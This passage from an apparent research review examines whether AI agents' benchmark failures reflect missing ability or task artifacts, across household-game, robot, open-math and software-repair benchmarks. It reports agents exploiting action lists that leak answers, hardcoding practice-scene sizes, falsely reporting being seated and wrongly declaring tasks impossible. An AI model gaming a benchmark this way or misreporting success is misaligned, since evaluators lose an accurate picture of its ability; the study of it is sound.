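3. Once it finds the target, it follows a fixed template for the type of task, such as take, clean and place.

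The script solved all 134 games in new rooms, averaging 9.7 steps. The benchmark's own expert program solved 90.3%. The script works because objects are in similar places across rooms and each type of task always has the same steps.

A version of the script that reads only the list of actions, not the description, also solved every new game, because "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" is listed only when the bowl is in that cabinet. The list is a task artifact because it reveals what the agent was supposed to notice. Unlike the cues that Yang and colleagues planted in training data, the list is always correct, so ordinary games would not reveal whether an agent depends on it.

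Chen and Chen therefore changed what the agents received. In the blind condition, they emptied every description but left the action list unchanged. In the decoy condition, they kept the descriptions but added an action for taking the target at every location, so the list no longer revealed where the target was. The table shows the results on 140 games in familiar rooms for small Qwen2.5 models, which other researchers had trained on ALFWorld with different reinforcement-learning methods.

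| Agent (training method) | Normal | Blind | Decoy | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters (PPO) | 58.6% | 23.6% | 49.3% | 15.0% |
| 1.5 billion parameters (GRPO) | 64.3% | 22.9% | 49.3% | 14.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters (GiGPO) | 75.7% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 27.9% |
| 7 billion parameters (GiGPO) | 97.1% | 78.6% | 89.3% | 35.0% |

The largest agent solved 78.6% of the games without descriptions, so most of its successes do not show that it could understand the descriptions. But it solved 89.3% with the decoys, so it could use the descriptions when the list was unreliable. Its score fell sharply only when both the descriptions and the list were degraded. The first agent in the table depended more on the descriptions and solved fewer than half as many games without them.

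Some of these losses may come from unfamiliarity. No agent had seen empty descriptions or false actions in training, so even an agent that normally paid attention to the room might handle them badly. Chen and Chen suggest training a control agent on the altered games, which would show how much of the loss remains once the changes are familiar.

They also removed the list altogether, and no agent then solved any games. The agents may have failed because they needed the list to find objects, because it supplied the exact names that the game accepts, or both. The largest agent, for example, wrote "go to coffee table 1" when the game required "coffeetable 1". A fixed list of valid names and commands, the same at every step, would help separate these causes by supplying the spelling without revealing where anything is.

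Another test examined how agents respond to feedback. At selected points, the researchers replaced the report of a successful action with "Nothing happens." and measured how much this raised the probability of the action that was now correct, on a scale from 0 (the agent ignored the change) to 1 (it followed the change fully). The largest agent scored 0.03. Yet when 30% of its actions actually had no effect, its success rate in new rooms fell only from 91.8% to 87.3%. It usually noticed the failure later, when the next action it needed was not allowed, so it took about seven extra steps per game.

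### Robot policies in rearranged scenes

Robot policies trained on demonstrations can have a similar weakness. LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate. In 2025, *LIBERO-PRO* changed the objects, their positions or the instructions. Scores that had been above 90% on the original tasks fell towards zero. If success depended only on general ability passing a threshold, moving a bowl should not cause such a collapse unless the new position was much harder to reach.

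Newer systems show that the changed tasks are possible. Many of these systems use a language model that writes programs to control the arm. The table combines results from *HexaShell* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) and *Skeptic* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

| System | Preparation for each changed task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Best learned policy on the public leaderboard | Not stated | 53% |
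| HexaShell with GPT-6 Astra | None | 78.3% |
| HexaShell with GPT-6 Astra | About a page of written guidance | 96.7% |
| ASPIRE with Claude Opus 4.6 | Practice runs | 58.3% |
| ASPIRE with GPT-6 Astra | Practice runs | 95.3% |
| ASPIRE with Claude Opus 5.5 | Practice runs | 98.6% |
| ASPIRE with Qwen3.8-27B | Practice runs | 63.4% |
| Skeptic with Qwen3.8-27B | Practice runs with measured feedback | 78.3% |

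The scores are not strictly comparable, because the ASPIRE and Skeptic runs covered only changes of position and task. The difference in preparation matters more. The 2025 policies faced the changes without preparation, while an ASPIRE agent revises its program on 15 practice versions of each changed task before being tested on 50 others. HexaShell without guidance comes closest to the original test, and its score of 78.3% suggests that GPT-6 Astra, unlike the earlier policies, does not depend much on familiar layouts.

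### Supplying a missing fact

The guidance in HexaShell can also show why an agent fails. If a short explanation turns failure into success, the agent already had the other skills the task needs. GPT-6 Astra controls the robot in HexaShell by writing short Python snippets that call 14 general tools for actions such as moving an arm or measuring an object's position. Another agent drafts about a page of guidance for each task from records of practice runs, and a person checks it.

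Gao and colleagues compared runs with and without guidance on RoboDojo, a benchmark of tabletop tasks for two robot arms. The test used different layouts from the practice runs. The table lists the five tasks that improved most, with the results out of 30 attempts and one important point from the guidance for each.

| Task | Without | With | What the guidance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a kong, a set of four mahjong tiles | 0 | 30 | Use the tile drawn from the wall, not the opponent's discard |
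| Fasten screws | 10 | 30 | The "screws" are bolts fixed to the table, so bring the nuts to them |
| Plug in a charger | 9 | 28 | Keep the charger level and let go only once it is fully in |
| Pack objects into a box | 8 | 26 | A box that has shifted but is upright still counts as aligned |
| Build a tower | 14 | 29 | Build each level from one pillar from each side of the table |

The mahjong result is the clearest. Without guidance the agent failed all 30 attempts, which would normally suggest a structural zero. With guidance it succeeded every time, so it could already see, grasp and place the tiles. In ten practice runs it had moved the discarded tile rather than the correct one, and all ten scored zero. The instructions did not make clear which tile to use, just as some tests in SWE-bench Verified required details that the bug report left out.

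The charger result is weaker evidence that the skill was already there. The guidance for that task is 61 lines long and includes how far above the socket to stop and how much tilt is too much. In practice runs, a charger tilted by three degrees or more never went in. Knowing such details is much of the skill of plugging something in, so the guidance supplied part of the skill as well as a fact about the task. Giving the agent one sentence of the guidance at a time would show which details mattered.

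Of 1,020 paired attempts, 234 succeeded only with guidance and 37 only without it. Before the guidance, nothing had slipped or blocked the robot's movement in 41% of failures on the five tasks in the table, compared with 13% of failures on the other tasks. When every movement works and the task still fails, the agent may well have misunderstood the task.

More detailed help is not always better. In an earlier version of the system, agents spent 769 rounds writing about 78,000 lines of code for special tools for the RoboDojo tasks. When the researchers froze the tools and ran them again, the tools passed only 36% of the practice episodes the agents had used to develop them. For seven tasks, the tools contained object sizes copied from the practice scenes. These tools are brittle heuristics because they work only when the objects have those sizes.

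Some failures had physical causes that no explanation could remove. The agent never managed to store tools in a toolbox, because a long tool gripped near its middle rotated between the robot's fingers and slid out. Scripted movements without the agent never placed the pliers either. A more capable language model would therefore probably still score zero on this task with this robot and its current way of grasping.

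### A strategy the model could use but not find

Sun and colleagues ran a similar test on Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model. They chose seven LIBERO-PRO tasks, such as opening a drawer or turning on a stove, where the model's programs had failed all 50 test episodes per task. They then gave the model strategies and code sketches that Claude Opus 5.5 had prepared for those tasks. Its new programs succeeded in 342 of 350 episodes.

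The small model could therefore carry out a good strategy but hadn't found one. The code made this test easier, because Claude had already done some of the programming. Still, the result rules out a broken task or a physical limit of the robot as the cause of the zeros.

The model often stopped searching because it wrongly decided that a task was impossible. In one run, the gripper closed on air next to a drawer handle. The software reported that the gripper had closed, the drawer did not move, and the agent concluded that something was mechanically blocking it. It then gave up on another task with the same drawer. In another run, a program failed to put a bottle in a basket in all 15 practice episodes. A second copy of the model tried again, failed, and also concluded that the placement was impossible. In a separate run of the whole experiment, the same model wrote a program that succeeded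 88% of the time.

A long series of failures can also mislead an evaluator. All 50 test episodes of a LIBERO-PRO task use the same program, so 50 failures are good evidence that the program does not work. They are much weaker evidence about the model's ability, because the model might write a better program next time.

When Sun and colleagues removed the false claims of impossibility from the model's notes and required it to try three different strategies, its performance hardly improved. It succeeded in only 9 of 350 episodes and kept trying small variations of the same idea. Their method, Skeptic, reports what each action physically did, for example that the gripper closed without an object between its fingers. With this information, the model reached success rates of 49% to 95% on five of the seven tasks, but it still failed completely at opening the bottom drawer and pushing a plate to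 the stove.

### Reaching the chair without sitting down

*HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can direct a simulated human body to find a piece of furniture and sit on it. Every half-second, the model chooses a simple movement, such as walking, turning or sitting at a given height. Separate software carries out the movement and keeps the body balanced. The model succeeds if the body's pelvis touches the right piece of furniture and the model then chooses to stop. The best of nine models, Gemini 3.1, succeeded in 16.8% of the sitting episodes.

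Huang and colleagues tested ten models on eight of these sitting tasks, and none completed any of them. In five of the eight, GPT-6 Astra came within 20 centimetres of the target and issued a command to sit. Gemini 4 Argon did so in seven. On one couch task, Gemini 4 Argon and the DeepSeek model reported being seated and stopped after 44 and 70 of the 101 allowed rounds, respectively. The checker rejected both attempts without giving a reason.

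The nine models in the original study succeeded in about 4% of sitting episodes on average. At that rate, 80 attempts would all fail about 4% of the time, so the 80 failures are less surprising than they look. But most of the ten models are newer, so one might expect them to do better. The budget did not cause the two failures on the couch, because both agents stopped before using it up.

The software around the model could cause some of the zeros. Siyao and colleagues' software keeps a written history, prompts the model for an intermediate goal, such as turning before sitting, and checks each proposed movement before the body carries it out. With all three, Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 18.9% of sitting episodes in a smaller test. Removing any one of them reduced this to zero. Without the intermediate goals, the agent reached its target slightly more often (30% against 27%) but never sat on it.

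An agent generally has to turn its back to a seat before sitting down, so its camera may no longer show the seat. A written history and an intermediate goal could help it keep track of the seat's position. Huang and colleagues deliberately used minimal software. If that software lacked these aids, adding them might let the same models sit successfully. Telling the agent after each command whether its pelvis is touching the seat would also help, because an agent that wrongly concludes it is seated has no reason to try again.

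## Open problems in mathematics

Sun and colleagues could give a small model a stronger model's strategy to show that their robot tasks were possible. An open problem in mathematics has no known solution to give a model, and nobody knows in advance how hard it is. The advantage is that a model can't have memorised the answer, provided the problem really is open.

Many of the early tests used problems posed by Paul Erdős, a 20th-century mathematician who worked mainly in number theory and combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online list of them. At the end of October 2025, 685 of the 1,105 problems on it were marked open.

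### Old solutions and unreported failures

A problem marked "open" on Bloom's list of Erdős problems may already have been solved. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the label roughly means that at least one mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and found none. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems went from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, some because a years-old solution turned up. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found existing solutions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

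Finding a forgotten paper is useful but takes a different skill from proving something new, and the two are easy to confuse when a model writes out a proof itself. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes several proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro produced in January 2026. One of the Erdős problems solved around that time, number 397, turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Another, number 728, was open but minor, and could be solved with known methods.

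Success rates were low when researchers counted the failures too. Google DeepMind screened 700 problems marked open and reported progress on 13. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that eight of the 13 were solutions found in the literature, so 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proofs. The other five solutions, or 0.7%, were apparently new (*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* counts four). In a later test, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, and it resolved nine, or 2.5%. Those nine statements came from seven problems, and the agent unambiguously settled four of those problems.

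Most announcements did not say how many problems had been tried. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) in *FrontierMath Erdős*, said, "Successes are announced and failures are not." In August 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten problems. Willison noted that the company did not say how many others it had tried. A rumour repeated by theHigherGeometer (2026) put the total at about 500. The announcement is consistent with solving ten problems out of ten or ten out of 500, which would be evidence of very different abilities.

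### About 4,000 problems with one prompt each

OpenAI did say how many problems it tried in its next release. On October 6, 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result used as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

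The 372 results amount to 9.3% of the problems tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% solve special cases. Full solutions alone amount to about 5.9% of the problems tried.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and 14 others needed repairs. Many of the results came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the problems, and in November the Xena Project put the share of papers with computer-checkable proofs at about 45%.

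A Lean proof rules out errors in the argument, but the formal statement can still differ from the problem mathematicians had in mind. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems, rejected one formal version of Vaught's conjecture, a well-known problem in logic, because it followed trivially from a standard assumption about infinite sets. An agent could have proved this version without addressing the conjecture's real difficulty. Erdős problem 741 was ambiguous, and Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent disproved it under one meaning of "density" and proved it under another. A third version remains open.

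### What a second attempt would add

The release includes about 3,628 problems with no result. With one attempt per problem, we can estimate only the average success probability, so we cannot tell how many of these problems are chance zeros. When N = 1, the expected share of successes in the zero-inflated formula is (1 − π)p, and many combinations of π and p give 9.3%. The table shows four of these combinations and the results we would expect from each if the same model tried all 4,000 problems again.

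| Structural zeros (π) | Success probability on the rest (p) | Results in the first run | Solved again in a second run | Newly solved in the second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.3% | 372 | 35 | 337 |
| 50% | 18.6% | 372 | 69 | 303 |
| 75% | 37.2% | 372 | 138 | 234 |
| 90.7% | 100% | 372 | 372 | 0 |

All four rows fit the October release equally well. In the first row, the model could have made progress on any of the 4,000 problems and happened to do so on 372. In the last row, it would never solve any of the others, however often it tried.

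The easiest way to tell these cases apart is to repeat some of the successes. If OpenAI reran 50 of the solved problems with the same model, we would expect it to solve about 5, 9, 19 or 50 of them again, depending on the row. Rerunning 50 of the failures would tell us less, because we would expect between three and five successes in each of the first three rows, and chance could easily hide differences that small.

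Adamczewski and Bloom ran a smaller test with repeated attempts. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. An agent had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, without network access or human help, for at most $300. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. The researchers then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets or different software. The table covers every finished attempt on the conjectures they retried.

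| Conjecture | Successes | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| #74, on graphs that are almost two-colourable | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| #126, on prime factors of sums | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #1, on sets whose subsets have different sums | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #548, on trees inside dense graphs | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571, on how many edges a graph can have | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

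The success probability clearly varied between conjectures. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 14 of these 192 attempts, or 7.3%. If every attempt had that chance of success, the probability of solving a given conjecture in all six attempts would be about one in seven million.

The last row is weak evidence about any one conjecture. Each of the 56 had about three attempts, and after three failures the 95% upper limit on the success probability is 63%. But together, the 172 failures put the average success probability on these conjectures below about 1.7%, so one more attempt at each would solve at most about one in expectation.

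Of the 56 conjectures GPT-6 Astra never solved, it probably missed a few by chance. If it had a one-in-three chance of solving a conjecture on each attempt, it would have a 44% chance of solving it exactly once in three attempts and a 30% chance of never solving it. It solved two conjectures exactly once in three attempts, so there may well be one or two of similar difficulty among the 56. But most of the 56 must have been far harder for it.

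The results also depended on budget. Four of the 14 successes cost more than $300, including both disproofs of conjecture #1, so that conjecture would have looked impossible to resolve under a strict $300 limit. Every failed attempt by GPT-6 Astra in the main test used its whole budget, but as with the security challenges, this doesn't show that it was close to a solution.

Some failures may come from the task format. An agent can find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean, often because the argument relies on standard results that are missing from Lean's library. A proof that a conjecture implies a more famous open problem also receives no credit, although mathematicians would value it.

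### Testing whether AI mainly finds counterexamples

These successes may depend on a narrower skill than proving theorems. A single counterexample refutes a statement about all graphs, and a computer can often check one quickly. A model that was good only at searching for counterexamples would solve the open problems that have one and fail on the rest, whatever their difficulty.

The best-known AI results from the first half and summer of 2026 encouraged this idea. The Decoder's *ai keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* describes how an OpenAI model refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture, open since 1946, in May. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* lists a July counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions, found with Claude, among the year's major results. Two earlier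 benchmarks of open problems also favoured this kind of success, because they accepted only answers that a program could check, such as a graph or a polynomial.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, tested the idea on a broader set of problems. The analysis ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, then counts which ones have been resolved and how. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

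Counterexamples are a minority of AI's results, but they should be the majority if AI were mainly good at finding them. The small difference between the AI and human shares means little by itself. If one fifth of 50 AI results were counterexamples, for example, the 95% margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way. That range would include the human share but not a majority.

The October release supports the same conclusion. Leech and colleagues classify 78 of its 372 results (21%) as counterexamples. *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), by the Chinese outlet 机器之心, reports a rough keyword search that found about 50 (13%) mentioning a disproof or counterexample. The share depends on the definition, but neither count is close to half. These counts don't independently confirm djbinder's figure, because the October results were a large part of the same wave.

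Ranking problems by mentions favours famous problems in large fields, and AI's record on obscure ones could be different. A more serious limit is that the test includes only successes. A counterexample exists only if the conjecture is false, and nobody knows how many of the conjectures that models tried were false. Suppose 10% were, and counterexamples made up 20% of the successes. The success rate on false conjectures would then be 2.25 times the rate on true ones. Models could therefore be better at finding counterexamples even if counterexamples were a minority of their successes. The comparison with human mathematicians helps only if they worked on a similar mix of true and false conjectures.

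The label "counterexample" can also be misleading about the skill involved. Conjecture #74 was that a certain kind of infinite graph exists no matter how strict a limit one sets on it. Adamczewski and Bloom list GPT-6 Astra's result as a disproof by counterexample, but the counterexample is a particular limit under which no such graph exists. Showing this took a general proof about every graph that satisfies the limit, so a search for a single unusual graph would not have disproved the conjecture.

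### Fields, methods and existing papers

A narrow skill could also produce successes in only a few areas of mathematics. Early AI results clustered in combinatorics and number theory, but people had mostly tried AI on Erdős problems, which come largely from those areas. The table of AI-assisted results in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) overlaps substantially with Bloom's list.

The October results cover 17 fields. Number theory accounts for 31 of the 372 results (8%), according to 机器之心. It makes up 117 (23%) of the problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which language models ranked by importance. The model may have been weaker in number theory, or OpenAI may have given it fewer problems from that field. Telling which would require knowing how many problems it failed in each field.

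The model did not do worse on important problems. Leech and colleagues count apparent proofs for 90 of the ProofAtlas top 500. If each proof corresponds to one of the 372 results, the success rate was at least 18% on top-500 problems and at most about 8% on the others. This doesn't contradict a threshold on general ability, because an important problem can be easier than an obscure one. OpenAI may also have put more effort into the famous problems. It says, for instance, that its most striking result in number theory did not come from the standard procedure.

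The repeated attempts at Erdős problems offer better evidence about methods. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that GPT-6 Astra's six disproofs of #74 used three distinct arguments, as did its four proofs of #126. An agent that relied on one memorised trick for each conjecture would have produced the same argument every time. The two disproofs of #1 were essentially the same, so the agent may have had only one approach to that problem.

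GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures on the list, which is too few to show that its successes cluster by field. Three of the five concern graphs, as do about 20 of the 68. Five conjectures chosen at random would include three or more about graphs roughly 15% of the time.

Many AI proofs build on existing work. Bloom writes that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI had been forgotten, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. He makes an exception for three famous problems, including the unit distance conjecture. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says he found a favourite trick of his in the October release. The trick replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from a different field. The model used it, along with two papers that rely on it, in two very different problems.

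This reuse is hard to call a brittle heuristic. Human mathematicians also solve new problems by applying old techniques in unexpected places, and much of the work is choosing the right technique. The week after the unit distance result, human researchers adapted the model's technique to disprove another major conjecture.

It is still unclear whether a model succeeds more often on problems close to existing papers, because nearly all the evidence comes from problems that models solved. A fair test would have mathematicians rate how close each problem is to known work before the model tries it. In a related experiment on conjectures about integer sequences, giving agents an offline library of mathematics papers did not improve their accuracy, though they may already have learned most of what they needed in training.

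The results also depend on each other, which makes counts of successes harder to interpret. Leech and colleagues point to a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release. One advance can therefore turn several failures into successes at once, so the 372 results are weaker evidence of broad ability than 372 unrelated results would be.

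### Human guidance and the Riemann hypothesis

An agent's chance of success also depends on how much help it gets. *From Solvers to Research* lists more than 110 Erdős problems on which AI worked with significant human involvement. Those results reflect the work of both people and AI, and the model might have failed alone.

The most famous example is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. According to the hypothesis, all the zeros apart from some well-understood ones have a real part of exactly 1/2. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts had proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, the first result to exclude a whole strip of possible locations.

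On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. A post by Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

The proof shows that Claude could carry out an extremely long and difficult argument. It is weaker evidence that Claude could have chosen the approach alone, since Alpöge helped choose it. We also cannot estimate a probability of success from the proof without knowing how many approaches they tried and abandoned.

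GPT-6 Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture #1 with much less guidance. The conjecture concerns sets of n whole numbers, none larger than N, in which every subset has a different sum. The first n powers of two form such a set, with N = 2^(n − 1). In 1931, Erdős conjectured that N is never smaller than some fixed fraction of 2^n. GPT-6 Astra proved that N can be smaller than any fixed fraction of 2^n if n is large enough.

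Bloom selected the conjecture, and he and Adamczewski supplied a precise statement, software and a library of papers, but no hints about the method. Bloom worked out a more natural way to understand the proof only after the agent had finished. The two successes in four attempts therefore measure what the agent could do by itself once someone had chosen the question.

To make a similar measurement for the Riemann hypothesis, one could run Claude without Alpöge's guidance and then add the guidance back one idea at a time, as the robot researchers could do with their written instructions. If adding one early suggestion were enough for Claude to find the proof, that idea would be the main thing it had lacked. The experiment needs a model trained before November 2026, because later models may have been trained on the proof. For the same reason, *OpenFrontiers* has moved four problems that were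 solved in 2026 from its open collection to a set that tests rediscovery.

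## The same tasks across many models and model generations

Repeated runs of one agent show which tasks it solves reliably but not why, because an agent with enough general ability for only some of the tasks can produce the same results as one that has memorised their answers. Running many agents on the same tasks helps distinguish these explanations. A stronger agent should solve every task a weaker one solves if a single ability determines success, but should often fail some of them if each agent relies on its own heuristics or memories.

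The grid shows both patterns for three agents and six tasks.

| Pattern | Agent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | Weak | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – |
| Nested | Middle | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – |
| Nested | Strong | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – |
| Scattered | Weak | – | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ |
| Scattered | Middle | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| Scattered | Strong | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | ✓ |

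Both patterns give the same average scores of 33%, 50% and 67%. In the nested pattern, the three agents together solve no more tasks than the strongest one does alone. In the scattered pattern, together they solve all six tasks, and the strongest agent fails task 5, which both of the others solve.

Even when one ability explains the results, a stronger agent rarely solves every task that a weaker one solves. If the stronger agent has an 80% chance of solving a task and the weaker one has a 40% chance, then with one run each, the weaker agent will succeed where the stronger one fails 8% of the time. Even if the stronger agent did solve every task the weaker one solved, that wouldn't prove general ability. Models train on much of the same public text, so a model that memorized more of it could solve everything that a model that memorized less can solve.

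### Nineteen agents on SWE-bench Verified

In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) compared 19 agents on the 500 repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Between them, the agents used 14 models and eight frameworks, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. The researchers measured agreement between each pair of agents as the share of tasks that both solved or both failed.

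Agents that ran the same model in different frameworks agreed on 93% of tasks when the model was Claude Opus 4.5, 85–88% when it was Claude 4 Sonnet and 71% when it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Agents that ran different models in the same framework mostly agreed on 60–80%. Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that the model, more than the framework, determines which tasks an agent solves.

However, two agents with very different success rates cannot agree on most tasks. In the SWE-agent framework, Claude 4 Sonnet solved 66.6% of tasks and Claude 3 Opus solved 15.1%, so they had to disagree on at least 51.5%. The number of tasks that only the weaker agent solved is more useful, and we can calculate it from the agreement and the two success rates. For the last two pairs in the table, we calculate an upper limit on this number from the lowest agreement that the researchers report for each framework.

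| Pair | Success rates | Solved only by the weaker agent | Expected if successes were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 in two frameworks | 79.2%, 78.3% | about 15 | 81 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet in two frameworks | 53.0%, 33.6% | about 24 | 79 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus in SWE-agent | 66.6%, 15.1% | at most about 5 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Devstral Small in OpenHands | 78.3%, 46.8% | at most about 8 | 51 |

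In each of the last two pairs, the model that solved more tasks also solved almost all the tasks the other solved, although these pairs have some of the lowest agreement in the study. Opus 4.5 solved nearly all of the about 234 tasks that Devstral solved.

Models with similar overall scores can succeed on different tasks. In the OpenHands framework, GPT-5 solved 71.8% of tasks and Claude 4 Sonnet solved 70.4%. No two models in that framework had the same outcome on more than 88% of tasks, so each of these two solved at least about 25 tasks that the other failed. Each agent ran only once per task, so some of this difference is due to luck.

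The order in which agents solved tasks did not always match human estimates of difficulty. All 19 agents failed on the same 55 tasks. Twelve of these required changing at most ten lines in a single file, and the benchmark's human reviewers had expected them to take less than an hour. The best agents found the right file for all twelve, but for ten they misjudged where or how broadly to change the code. In one task, the resolution of a figure doubled every time a program saved and reloaded it. The agent tried to stop the display code from doubling the value, while the human fix stopped the program from saving the doubled value.

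Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute these failures to weak reasoning about how parts of a program fit together. If so, the twelve tasks require something that the size of the change doesn't measure. But SWE-bench Verified has many tests that reject correct repairs, so some of the twelve tasks may be faulty. On average, the twelve had twice as many tests of the repair itself as similar tasks that every agent solved.

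A long failed run is not in itself a sign that the agent was stuck, because agents take longer on hard tasks and also fail them more often. Each of the 19 agents took 14% to 112% more steps when it failed than when it succeeded. But when agents are compared on the same task, those that succeeded took about 10% more steps on average than those that failed.

### How much several agents solve together

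A large combined score may not mean that agents have different skills. *FDE-Bench*, by Ding, Zhan and colleagues (2026), tests whether agents can set up software so that it runs reliably on a server. Seven models each solved between 52.9% and 75.0% of its 136 tasks. Together they solved 92.6%, which is 17.6 percentage points more than the best model alone.

Each model attempted each task only once, so part of that gain must be luck. Seven attempts by the same model would also solve more tasks than a single attempt would. The ten tasks that all seven models failed were solvable, since each had a reference solution. Claude Opus 5 later solved earlier versions of four of them.

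Results from two models suggest that repairing setups and building them take separate skills. DeepSeek V4 Flash repaired 62 of 70 broken setups but built only 28 of 66 new ones, while GPT-5.6 Terra repaired 56 and built 39. DeepSeek did better at repairing and Terra did better at building, which a single ability could not explain. The difference is larger than we would usually expect from chance, but this pair is the most extreme of 21 possible pairs, so the evidence is modest.

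*CWE-bench*, which Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues released in November 2026, gave each agent four attempts per task. The agents had to find and repair security flaws in 250 code repositories without being told what the flaws were. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 198 tasks at least once, Muse Wonder 197 and Gemini 4 Argon 193. All three solved the same 159 tasks, and together they solved 226.

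We can estimate how many of the 28 tasks added by the other two agents came from having more attempts. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 67.1% of its attempts and failed 52 tasks all four times. A beta distribution fitted to those two numbers predicts that it would solve about 213 tasks if it had twelve attempts at each. So extra attempts by Opus alone could account for about 15 of the 28.

The same curve predicts that two separate sets of four attempts by Opus 5.5 would each solve about ten tasks that the other missed, or about 20 in total. Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never did, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Opus 5.5 never did, for a total of 50. Luck alone does not explain a difference that large.

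The remaining differences may not come from security skill, because attempts that a safety filter blocked counted as failures and the agents ran in different frameworks. Excluding the blocked attempts and running both models in the same framework would give a better measure of the difference in skill.

### Runs that drift off course

An agent can also fail a task it has just solved. *Capable but Unreliable*, by the independent researcher Wilson Lee (2026), analyses results from Toolathlon, in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, using applications such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops.

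| Result in three runs | Pairs of model and task | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Three failures | 1,485 | 65.0% |
| One or two successes | 515 | 22.5% |
| Three successes | 286 | 12.5% |

In these results, two randomly chosen runs of the same agent on the same task would have the same outcome about 85% of the time. Different agents using the same model agreed about as often on SWE-bench Verified, so much of their disagreement may have come from random variation between runs rather than differences between frameworks. The benchmarks differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

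Lee looked for what separated successes from failures in the 515 mixed pairs. For each task, the study identified the tools used in more than half of the successful runs, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the one under study. If C is this set of usual tools and T is the set of tools used in a particular run, then

adherence = (number of tools in both T and C) / (number of tools in T or C).

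A run that uses exactly the usual tools scores 1. Successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed runs by the same model on the same task. This difference was not detectable in the first half of a run and became clear only near the end. The first tool chosen did not predict success. After using an unusual tool, an agent was 22.7 percentage points more likely to use another one next.

Lee concludes that the models were able to do these tasks and failed because small random departures accumulated. The first claim is well supported, because each model solved each task at least once. The evidence that this drift caused the failures is weaker. The three runs differ only by chance, but chance affects more than the choice of tools. An agent might enter a wrong number in a spreadsheet, notice that something is wrong and open extra tools to look for the problem, in which case the error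 would have caused the drift.

An intervention would help settle this. Lee estimates that if the third of runs with the lowest adherence were restarted three quarters of the way through, their success rate would rise by 8.8 points. But an evaluator can identify the usual tools only after several agents have solved the task, so this method would not work on a new task.

The study does not explain the 1,485 pairs with no success. Most of them would probably keep failing, since a beta distribution fitted to the table predicts that three more runs of each pair would produce a success in about 150 of them.

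### Fitting one ability, or several

Researchers can test whether a single ability explains the results by fitting an item response model to all of them at once. Buran and Čadek did this for Toolathlon with a Rasch model, which assumes that success falls equally steeply with difficulty on every task.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *HSPR*, fitted a more flexible model to agents' results on four versions of SWE-bench:

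logit P = b + aθ + v·u.

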